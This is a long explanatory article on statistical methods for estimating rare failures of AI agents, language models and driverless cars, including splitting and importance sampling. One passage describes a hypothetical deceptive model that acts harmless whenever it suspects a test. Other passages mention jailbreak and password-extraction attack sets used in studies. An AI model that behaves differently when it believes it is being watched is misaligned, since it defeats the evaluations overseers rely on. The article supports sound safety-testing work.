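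A stronger alteration can also miss a route to the rare output that a weaker one covered. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved their sampling point further along the path, the typical error of importance sampling stayed at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate became 283 times too low. One output had supplied 99% of that estimate at the previous point, and the new sample did not include it.

Extrapolation has a similar weakness. Suppose the failure in the numerical example has a second form, which occurs in 0.05% of outputs at every point on the path. The total rate is then 10.05%, 1.05% and 0.15% at the three measured points. A line fitted to the logarithms of these rates predicts 0.017% at s = 1, but the true rate is 0.06%. When the logarithm of each form's rate follows its own straight line, the logarithm of the total bends upwards, so extrapolating towards the safer model always gives too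 low a rate.

The opposite error occurs if the evaluator measures where failures are too common. The rate can't rise above 100%, so the curve flattens near that limit and the slope is too shallow. The method therefore gives no estimate if more than half of the sampled outputs fail. On one task that this rule excluded, extrapolation would have given estimates 11 and 71 times too high for the two models.

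A large gap between the extrapolated estimate and the importance sampling estimate suggests that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they depend on the same sampled failures and can miss the same route to failure.

### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

Importance sampling and extrapolation both need at least some failures to work with. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, argues for methods that need none. It asks how often a model acts catastrophically over a distribution of inputs, when the inputs that cause this may be too rare for any search to find.

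The main concern is a model that pretends to be harmless and avoids harmful actions whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. The chance of this may be far too small to show up in any sample, but it would still be much larger than the chance that a harmless model causes a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. Even a rough estimate of the probability might therefore be enough to tell the two models apart.

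The Center proposes deriving the estimate from the model's internal structure. In its example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, even though nobody has seen all 20 active together.

This estimate multiplies the rates of 20 component errors as if they were independent. The individual rates alone allow the rate of all 20 occurring together to be anywhere from 0 to 1%, so a single shared cause could make the estimate too low by up to 38 orders of magnitude. The Center starts by assuming independence and revises that assumption when the structure of the model gives a reason to.

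Finding those reasons is difficult. One of its methods tracks an approximate distribution of the model's internal activity from layer to layer. For example, a network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might compute the same function again and check whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that can't follow the computation treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The approximation errors in the two layers are correlated, just as component errors can be.

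The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. It also notes that estimating such probabilities accurately is computationally intractable in general. It hopes only for estimates good enough to detect a model that sometimes chooses to cause harm.

### From short outputs to agent runs

The weight of an output is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the models add up over a long run. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with standard deviation σ. Over L tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has variance L × σ² and roughly follows a bell curve. For weights of this kind,

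effective sample size / number of samples = exp(−L × σ²).

A σ of 0.1 means that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. Over 1,000 tokens the formula gives e⁻¹⁰, so only about one sample in 22,000 counts:

| Tokens in the run | Share of samples that count, σ = 0.1 | Share of samples that count, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 90% |
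| 10,000 | practically none | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically none | 1 in 22,000 |

To keep the same share when runs become 100 times longer, the altered model has to stay ten times closer to the original at every token. But it must also make the failure common, which requires large changes somewhere.

All three studies tested only short outputs, so they can't show how serious this problem is. The longest outputs in Yang and colleagues' experiments had 50 tokens. Reichherzer and colleagues set a limit of 48 tokens for expressions and at most 256 for functions. Angell and colleagues used single answers to single questions, from models that don't reason at length before answering. None of the models used tools. An agent that works for an hour can easily produce tens of thousands of tokens, and some of the runs in which Claude models entered real systems lasted more than a day.

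Tool use alone does not invalidate the method. The probability of a run includes the probability of every response from the environment, but a server responds to a command in the same way whichever model sent it. Those factors are therefore the same in p and q and cancel, so the evaluator needs only the factors for the agent's own tokens. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user but have not tested it. Altering the agent does not change the environment, so if one server in a thousand has a stale label, the altered agent will encounter one no more often than the original does.

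An evaluator can limit how uneven the weights become in a long run by altering the agent only at a few decisive points. Each token the original model generates contributes a factor of exactly 1, so a 10,000-token run with 50 altered tokens has weights no more uneven than those of a 50-token output. In the company's case, these points could be when the agent identifies the system, chooses a credential or handles the backup. But the evaluator has to know in advance which points matter, and a mistake that begins anywhere else stays as rare as it was. Splitting doesn't need these weights because it restarts the unaltered agent from partial failures.

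## Splitting: restarting agent runs from partial failures

Splitting estimates the rate of a rare failure without altering the agent. The evaluator runs the agent as usual, picks out the runs in which it makes the first mistake the failure requires, and restarts many copies of each from that point. In some copies the agent makes the second mistake, and the evaluator copies those again from there.

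Splitting comes from nuclear physics. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who credited the mathematician John von Neumann. Kahn and Harris were studying how particles get through a radiation shield. Very few simulated particles do, so the method copies those that have got partway. Others rediscovered it many times, including engineers estimating how often telephone and data networks lose packets.

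### Three stages for three mistakes

A conjunctive failure has natural stages: one mistake made, two made, all made. Suppose the invented company spends 1,000 runs on each stage:

1. It runs the agent 1,000 times. Error A, the unchecked guess, occurs in 50 runs (5%).
2. It restarts 20 copies of each of those 50 runs from the moment A occurred. Of the 1,000 copies, 200 also contain B, the stray credential (20%).
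3. It restarts 5 copies of each of those 200 from the moment both errors were present. Of these 1,000 copies, 100 also contain C, the removed backup (10%).

The estimated loss rate is 5% × 20% × 10% = 0.1%, or 1,000 losses a day. This is ten times the rate we would get by treating the mistakes as independent and multiplying their individual rates. The calculation uses the chain rule of probability, and each conditional rate is measured in runs where the next mistake is common enough to count.

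Counting copies gives the same answer. Each original run that got through the first two stages had 20 × 5 = 100 final copies, so 100 losses among the copies are worth one loss in the original 1,000 runs. With N₀ runs in the first stage, R₁, R₂ and so on copies at each restart, and N_m failures at the end of m stages, Hodgson and colleagues give

estimate = N_m / (N₀ × R₁ × … × R₍m−1₎).

This estimate is unbiased, and its starting points are more realistic than prepared states because they come from the agent's own runs.

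The errors don't have to occur in the order A, B, C. If the agent picked up the credential before it made its guess, all 20 copies contain B from the start. The calculation is still valid, but those 20 copies provide only one observation of B. The stages should therefore follow the order in which the errors usually happen. If the order varies, the company can define the stages by how many of the errors the agent has made.

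### Copies that share a past

If all the copies in a stage behaved independently, each stage would add (1 − p)/(N × p) to the squared relative error, where p is the stage's rate and N its number of runs. For the company,

0.95/50 + 0.80/200 + 0.90/100 = 0.032,

and the square root is 18%. With 3,000 ordinary runs, the company would expect three losses and a relative error of 58%. It would need about 31,000 ordinary runs to get down to 18%. The copies are also cheaper than full runs, because they only have to finish the task.

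The true error is larger because the 1,000 copies in the second stage start from only 50 histories. Suppose a fifth of the servers have a stray credential in plain sight, and an agent that has guessed wrong always uses it on those servers and never finds one on the others. Whether B follows A then depends entirely on the server, so all 20 copies of a run have the same outcome, and the stage is only as informative as 50 runs.

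| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Splitting, copies fully independent | 18% |
| Splitting, B already settled when A occurs | 33% |
| Splitting, B and C already settled when A occurs | 100% |
| 3,000 ordinary runs | 58% |

In the third row, the 1,000 original runs contain one doomed run on average, and copying it adds no information. Splitting then does worse than ordinary sampling, because two thirds of the budget went to copies.

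The company can check for this problem by tracing the 100 losses back to the original runs. The estimate is well supported if they descend from 30 of the 50 runs with error A, but little more reliable than a count of two if they descend from only two. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the estimates gives a more realistic measure of the error than the formula does.

### Choosing stages and copies

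Hodgson and colleagues describe an efficient arrangement in which a run has about the same chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and the number of copies is 1 divided by that chance. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that means three stages of 10% each, with ten copies per restart. With too few copies, the runs die out before the last stage, and with too many, the number of runs grows rapidly. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) credits a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues with the advice to keep the number of runs stable.

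The company doesn't know the stage rates in advance. It can estimate them in a small pilot, or fix the number of restarts at 1,000 per stage and start each from a randomly chosen run that reached that stage.

Under ideal conditions, the cost of splitting grows slowly as the failure becomes rarer. These are the runs needed for a relative error of 10% if each stage has a rate of 10% and all copies are independent:

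| Failure rate | Ordinary runs | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 8,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 14,400 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 32,400 |

However, three errors give only three stages. If the agent removes the backup in one of every 1,000 runs that contain A and B, the last stage is itself a rare event and must be divided into smaller steps.

Adaptive multilevel splitting finds those steps as it goes. It needs a score for how close a run has come to failure. The algorithm deletes the runs with the lowest peak scores. It replaces each with a copy of a better run up to the point where that run first passed the deleted run's peak score, then continues the copy with fresh randomness. Repeating this pushes the whole group of runs towards failure. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) proves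 that the estimate is unbiased whatever the score, for processes that move in discrete time steps.

The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Bréhier and colleagues tested two versions with small errors in how they handled tied scores and chose the exact restart point. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 8 billion, the worse version's estimate was nearly 100 times too low. A score that only counts the agent's mistakes would produce ties constantly, since it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

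### A weighted ensemble of unfinished outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applied a relative of splitting to text. Chemists had used this method to simulate proteins since 1996. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished outputs, each weighted by its share of the total probability. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the outputs into groups, gives every group about the same number of copies, and divides each group's weight equally among its copies.

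Suppose the company has 100 unfinished runs with a weight of 1% each, and five of them contain error A. The method would replace the 95 runs without A with 50 runs weighing 1.9% each, and the five with A with 50 runs weighing 0.1% each. Ten times as many runs now continue from error A, and each counts a tenth as much. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the runs that end in failure. Unlike the company's three-stage procedure, this method keeps running cases without A, so it can still find a loss that happens another way.

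The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its precision depends heavily on whether the groups separate outputs with different prospects. For the main test, a 33-million-parameter model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a story that a classifier rated as highly toxic. Liu and colleagues tried grouping unfinished stories by the classifier's score. They also tried grouping them by the model's internal activity until the eighth checkpoint and by the score after that. Efficiency here is the number of ordinary samples that would give the same precision as one sample from the method:

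| Grouping of unfinished stories | Final stories rated toxic | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity (average over all tokens), then score | 77% | 2.16 |
| Internal activity (latest token only), then score | 54% | 1.01 |
| Score throughout | 97% | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.18 |

The score alone produced the most toxic stories but did worse than ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that a toxicity score measures only what a text already contains. The beginning of a story contains almost nothing to measure, so beginnings with very different chances of turning toxic get similar scores and are put in the same group.

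Even the best version reduced the variance by only about a factor of two compared with ordinary sampling. The true rate was about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the standard error of a single estimate was about 160% of the rate, compared with about 240% for ordinary sampling. The importance sampling method from Angell and colleagues, with the same budget, varied more than ordinary sampling would have. For the versions that used internal activity, the averages over 40 repetitions came within 1% to 4% of the reference rate. That closeness is partly luck, because the reference rate is itself uncertain by 28%. It came from about a million ordinary stories, of which only about 13 were toxic.

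The team also estimated how often Llama 3.1 8B gives harmful answers to particular prompts, using 1,024 samples per estimate. For a disinformation prompt, the estimates averaged 2.2%, against a reference of 2.6%. Their standard deviation was 0.52 percentage points, about the same as the 0.50 expected from 1,024 ordinary answers. For a prompt about illegal goods, with a rate of 0.25%, the method's estimates varied less than those from ordinary sampling, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points compared with 0.16, though over only five repetitions.

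The method also allows the same samples to be reused if the definition of failure changes. After generating the stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about six times as common, and recalculated the rate. The three versions that used internal activity were off by 1% to 2%. The importance sampling methods gave rates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the old definition. A company that later decides to count partial data losses as failures could likewise reuse its runs.

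### Splitting over prompts

If the randomness is in the input instead of the run, there is no halfway point to restart from. Subset simulation adapts splitting to this case. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains that the method represents the rare event as the last of a series of nested events, the way ten heads in a row requires nine, which requires eight. To refill each stage, the algorithm makes small random changes to the inputs that met the stage's threshold and keeps only the changed inputs that still meet it.

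*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks. One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 172 safety properties that the network was known to violate on some inputs. Ordinary sampling found no violation for eight of the properties, even with ten billion samples for each. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in three seconds, compared with three minutes for ordinary sampling.

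Three studies from 2026 apply splitting to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a model produces 20,000 tokens or more in reply to a random string of tokens. The method needs only the responses, so the study could test commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. After 3,700 prompts, the estimate was 1 in 3,000. Without splitting, 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one response of 20,000 tokens or more. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

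These rates apply only to the random prompts. When Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts differently, the estimate for one Nvidia model fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average of five estimates agreed with the direct count, but the team makes no claim about accuracy at rates too low to check this way.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often users get a model to break its safety rules. Its score comes from the internal activity of a second model that judges the answers. The best score gave an average error of 2.6%, compared with 56.6% for a score that had worked well on images. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% only shows agreement within that margin. The rarity was also partly assumed, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time and the team multiplied this by an assumed share of attackers,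 such as one user in 1,000.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested much rarer events, with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. In each event, a small model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. Their algorithm changes the model's internal activity directly instead of its input, so it needs an approximation of the normal distribution of that activity. Its estimates were less biased than those of the strongest existing method but more scattered, and a few were far too low. Parulekar and Liu attribute these low estimates to errors in the approximate distribution. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method scored better because it tends to overestimate.

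### What an agent's environment has to allow

None of these studies restarted an agent that uses tools. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) lists two requirements for splitting. The evaluator must be able to pause the system and resume it from the same state, and what happens after each restart must be independent of the other restarts.

For a language model that only writes text, the state is the text so far. For the company's agent, it also includes files, databases, running processes, credential permissions, and anything the harness stores. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) stores a checkpoint with all of this whenever a simulated run reaches a new stage. A company can do the same by running the agent in a virtual machine and saving snapshots. It can't snapshot outside services, so it has to replace them with simulated versions.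 If one copy of the run deletes a file on a shared server, the next copy starts from a different state, and the measured stage rates are no longer valid.

If the agent always picks its most likely token, or if a cache returns stored replies, 20 restarted copies may all repeat the same run without anyone noticing. Simulated users and delayed responses also need new random draws, but only for events after the restart, because redrawing something the agent has already seen would contradict its history.

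The evaluator then needs a score that rises before the failure. Code can detect B and C in the system's records at the step where they happen. Error A is harder to detect because it requires judging whether the agent checked its guess. If a model makes that judgement and misses a tenth of the cases, the procedure never restarts those runs. The estimated loss rate is then about 10% too low, assuming the missed runs are as dangerous as the rest. Between the stages, the score has to reflect what the agent is likely to do next. An agent that has started listing old backups may be closer to deleting one than an agent that is reading a log, although both have made two errors.

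### A route that the score overlooks

A score can measure progress along one route to failure well but barely register progress along another. Bréhier and colleagues show this with a simulated particle that can travel between two valleys through an upper or a lower channel. They scored it by its horizontal position and used 100 copies per estimate. In about 98% of the estimates in which any copy crossed, every copy that crossed used the lower channel. At one temperature setting, these estimates averaged about a third of the true rate. In 1 of every 2,000 estimates, every copy that crossed used the upper channel, and those estimates averaged about 3,000 times the true rate.

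As with importance sampling, the estimate is still right on average, but an evaluator who runs the procedure ten times will almost certainly get ten similar estimates that are all too low. When the team scored the particle by its distance from the start instead, about half of the estimates used each channel and the results varied much less. Bréhier and colleagues recommend comparing several scores, since all of them should give the same average. In their hardest case, three scores still gave different results after 6 million repetitions.

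The company could overlook the stale label as a route to failure. In the beta-factor example, the label causes losses in 0.2% of runs, while chance coincidences cause them in 0.0085%. The first 1,000 runs include two with the label on average, but none in 14% of experiments. Later stages can't correct for this, because restarting a run doesn't move it to another server. The company would then see about 18 losses in the final stage, all from chance coincidences, and its estimate would be about 25 times too low.

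In this case, 3,000 ordinary runs would be better, because they would miss the label only 0.2% of the time. Splitting helps with what the agent does after the first mistake. If the danger comes from the starting situation, the company has to sample more starting situations.

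## Driverless-car testing: sampling the situations in which mistakes coincide

In driverless-car testing, the danger often comes from the situation, such as a reckless driver in the next lane, so engineers alter the traffic without changing the car. Driverless cars also have a public safety record covering hundreds of millions of miles, which AI agents mostly lack.

### Crashes that need two mistakes

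Many crashes are conjunctive failures, in which another driver makes a mistake and the driverless car responds badly. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated crash in which a car hit a vehicle in the adjacent lane after swerving to avoid another that had cut in front of it.

By the chain rule, the rate of crashes from dangerous cut-ins is the rate of those cut-ins times the chance that the car crashes when one happens. Suppose, hypothetically, that another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles and the car crashes 1% of the time, which makes one crash per million miles. Seeing 100 crashes would take about 100 million miles of ordinary driving, but only about 10,000 staged cut-ins. Researchers can estimate the rate of cut-ins from recordings of human traffic. The staged cut-ins must have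 the same mix of speeds and distances as real ones, because the car's chance of crashing depends on both.

### How many miles without a death

The direct way to estimate a driverless fleet's death rate is to drive the cars and count deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles this would take. American traffic kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the fleet's rate equals the human one.

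This calculation leaves out what the engineers knew before testing began. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a full distribution of belief about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When there are few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which engineers can rarely justify in full. In the conservative method, they provide only one or two statements, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is at most ε". The analysis then uses whichever prior fits those statements and gives the least reassuring answer.

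With no deaths, that prior is easy to find. Let θ be the engineers' confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the highest acceptable rate. A clean record favours low rates, so the least reassuring prior puts all of θ at exactly ε and the rest of the belief just above p, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n clean miles, the odds that the rate is acceptable are

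θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

Take p as the human death rate and ε as a hundredth of it:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 95% here is a degree of belief about this particular car. RAND's 95% instead means that a car worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record.

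The result is only as reliable as the value used for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a subsystem more thoroughly than a neural network. They also suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed the same checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. A death is least likely if the car is nearly perfect, so the least reassuring prior now moves θ to the lowest rate the engineers think possible. They have to set this limit above zero, because otherwise no number of further clean miles would help. Zhao and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an example, since a tyre can always fail. With that limit and a prior confidence of 90%, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.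 By RAND's method, it rises from 275 million to about 435 million.

The invented company could use the same formula. If it has good reason to be 90% confident that its loss rate is at most one in a million, it would need about 7,500 clean runs, instead of 30,000, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. A verified rule that delays every deletion by 48 hours might justify that prior confidence. Multiplying the marginal rates of A, B and C would not, because the prior would then depend on assuming that they are independent.

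### Traffic trained to cause trouble

To estimate a car's crash rate without driving all those miles, Feng and colleagues built a simulator from recordings of human driving. Ten times a second, the simulator selects each surrounding vehicle's next manoeuvre from 33 options, such as changing lane or braking, using the probabilities found in real traffic.

They then altered the traffic at risky moments. A formula picks out the vehicle best placed to cause a crash and that vehicle's most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network sets the probability that the vehicle makes this manoeuvre, while all the others drive normally. An importance weight on each crash corrects for the alteration. Because most manoeuvres are unaltered, the weights don't become wildly uneven on long drives.

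The network was hard to train because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic. The team's solution was dense reinforcement learning, which deletes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the rest together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment the method keeps. On a two-lane highway, the method skipped 99.8% of time steps. In a simpler task, where the goal was only to make the car crash as often as possible, the network made no progress when trained on all the data.

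The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
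| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the first row, the altered traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100, because the crashes had uneven weights. The 91,000 tests would contain about 290 crashes, whereas 30 crashes with equal weights would have given the same precision.

For the last two rows, Feng and colleagues put a Lincoln with open-source driving software on an empty track and added virtual vehicles to its software's input. The main evidence that the reweighted rates are correct comes from the simulator, where they also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The two methods gave similar overall crash rates and similar types and severity of crashes. At the measured rate, the ordinary tests contained about 37 crashes, too few to reveal an error of 10% or 20%. The same check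 on a real car would take more than 20 million drives.

In one variant, the network learned from the traffic it was currently controlling. Crashes became increasingly frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The method also alters only one vehicle at a time, so a crash that needs two other drivers to err at the same moment becomes only somewhat more common. Feng and colleagues expect that extending the method to several vehicles will be straightforward.

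Others have since built on the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024; journal version 2025) uses dense reinforcement learning to generate test environments adaptively. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as a way to expose failures and adds a continuous measure of risk to guide the learning.

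### The record on the road

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
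| – at intersections, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| – front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| – single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Single-vehicle crashes can happen without another driver's mistake, and Waymo has almost none that cause injury. Nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear. Some of these probably required only the other driver's error, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and a car that has stopped correctly can still be hit from behind.

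The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked an earlier part of Waymo's safety record in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, IIHS counted 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

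With 183 injury crashes, the standard error of the rate is about 7%. Three serious crashes are consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be as low as 85%. The total distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a record without deaths and a car that doesn't change, and Waymo's software has changed. The record also can't confirm the simulated rates from Feng and colleagues, because they tested different cars.

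Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, reported more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway service and updated the software. ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) that, according to the federal safety regulator, all the recalled vehicles had the fault.

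Waymo cars entered a construction zone again on 5 November, when three drove into the same one in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

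Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, which is a common-cause failure. Three entries into one zone are therefore closer to one observation than to three. Similarly, miles driven by thousands of identical cars are less independent than the rule of three assumes.

Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. A crash would also have required a worker or a vehicle in the car's path. The problem therefore did not appear in crash statistics. California acted on the component error, calling it an imminent hazard because people and equipment are present in construction zones.

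### Searching for the questions that a model gets wrong

For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and an evaluator can alter the distribution of prompts as Feng and colleagues altered traffic. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions. A model answered each version several times, and its final answer was the one it gave most often.

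Failures were heavily concentrated on particular numbers. In one template, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. The fraction was 2/7 in about 82% of the cases that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, got wrong. In another template, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The team found such values with the cross-entropy method. It starts with random questions and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. It then makes the values in those questions more likely, draws a new set of questions, and repeats. The final estimate gives a failure less weight the more the method raised the probability of its question. The sample also includes some ordinary random questions so no weight can become very large.

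In the best case, this method needed 1/156 as many answers as random sampling for the same precision. The reduction depended on how concentrated the failures were. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, it was a factor of 3.7 when the model voted over four answers and a factor of 16 when the model voted over 16. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next and leaves those that recur on the same questions.

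The estimates also differed between models that looked equally good. On one template, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000 questions, but the failure rates the team measured to within about 1% were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%. The search can't begin until random questions have produced a failure, and the team left out combinations of model and template that had too few failures. At a rate of one failure in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 random questions, each answered several times, to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

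The method also learns about each blank separately, which makes it less efficient for failures that need several mistakes at once. Suppose an agent fails on tasks with three particular features, and equally often on tasks with three different ones. The method would make all six features common without learning which belong together. Only a quarter of its samples would then contain a complete set of three, though the estimate would still be unbiased.

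### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require observing a failure. A prompt that normally gets a safe answer still has some small probability of getting a harmful one. An evaluator can often calculate that probability from the model's token probabilities, and the highest values in a small test give some indication of the highest values in a large deployment.

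Let p be a prompt's probability of a harmful answer. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the riskiest prompts, log S is often close to a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000. The exponent has halved from −6 to −3, and if the trend follows a straight line, it halves again with every further factor of ten. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^−1.5, or about 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18%. A test of 1,000 prompts might show no harmful answers, even though, by this forecast, a deployment 100 times larger is likely to contain a prompt that often produces one.

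Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In their tests of the riskiest prompt, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out when the forecast runs high or low. They split its error into three parts:

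- Random variation in the ten highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, because the standard way of placing those scores makes the line too steep on average.
- If the true tail curves away from the straight line, the forecast can err in either direction. It is too low when the highest scores rise faster than the line.
- If the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test happened to miss, the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot.

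To create the third case, they built sets of prompts designed to extract a secret password from a model, in which 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to the especially effective ones.

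The forecast was also too low when Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and for all eleven models the forecast underestimated the highest probability in the larger set. The forecast's usual upward bias therefore can't be relied on as a safety margin.

To remedy this, they train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much rarer. Training against a measurement can also make the measurement unreliable. For example, a model could learn to reveal the password later in its reply than the evaluator looks. They checked for this in a harder version of the experiment by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the larger models, and the trained model never revealed the password.

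### When the test differs from real use

The company can now account for the stale label that splitting tends to miss. In the beta-factor example, the label is present in 0.2% of runs and always leads to a loss. If the company puts it into 100 of 200 test runs, those 100 runs end in a loss. The label is 250 times more common in the test than in real use, so each loss counts as 1/250 of a loss, and the estimated loss rate is 100 / 250 / 200, or 0.2%. The other 100 runs are far too few to reveal the chance losses, which occur in 0.0085% of runs, but those hardly affect the total.

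The 0.2% has to come from records of real use. If stale labels appear in the records half as often as they occur, the estimate will be half the true rate. If nobody knows that labels go stale, no test run will include a stale label, and there will be no loss to reweight.

Simulated traffic has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues describe a standard model that divides driving conditions into six layers. They mainly simulated two of them, moving objects and road geometry, and left out others, including weather and temporary road changes such as construction zones. Their method could have made reckless lane changes arbitrarily common without ever producing the situation that led Waymo to stop driving on freeways.

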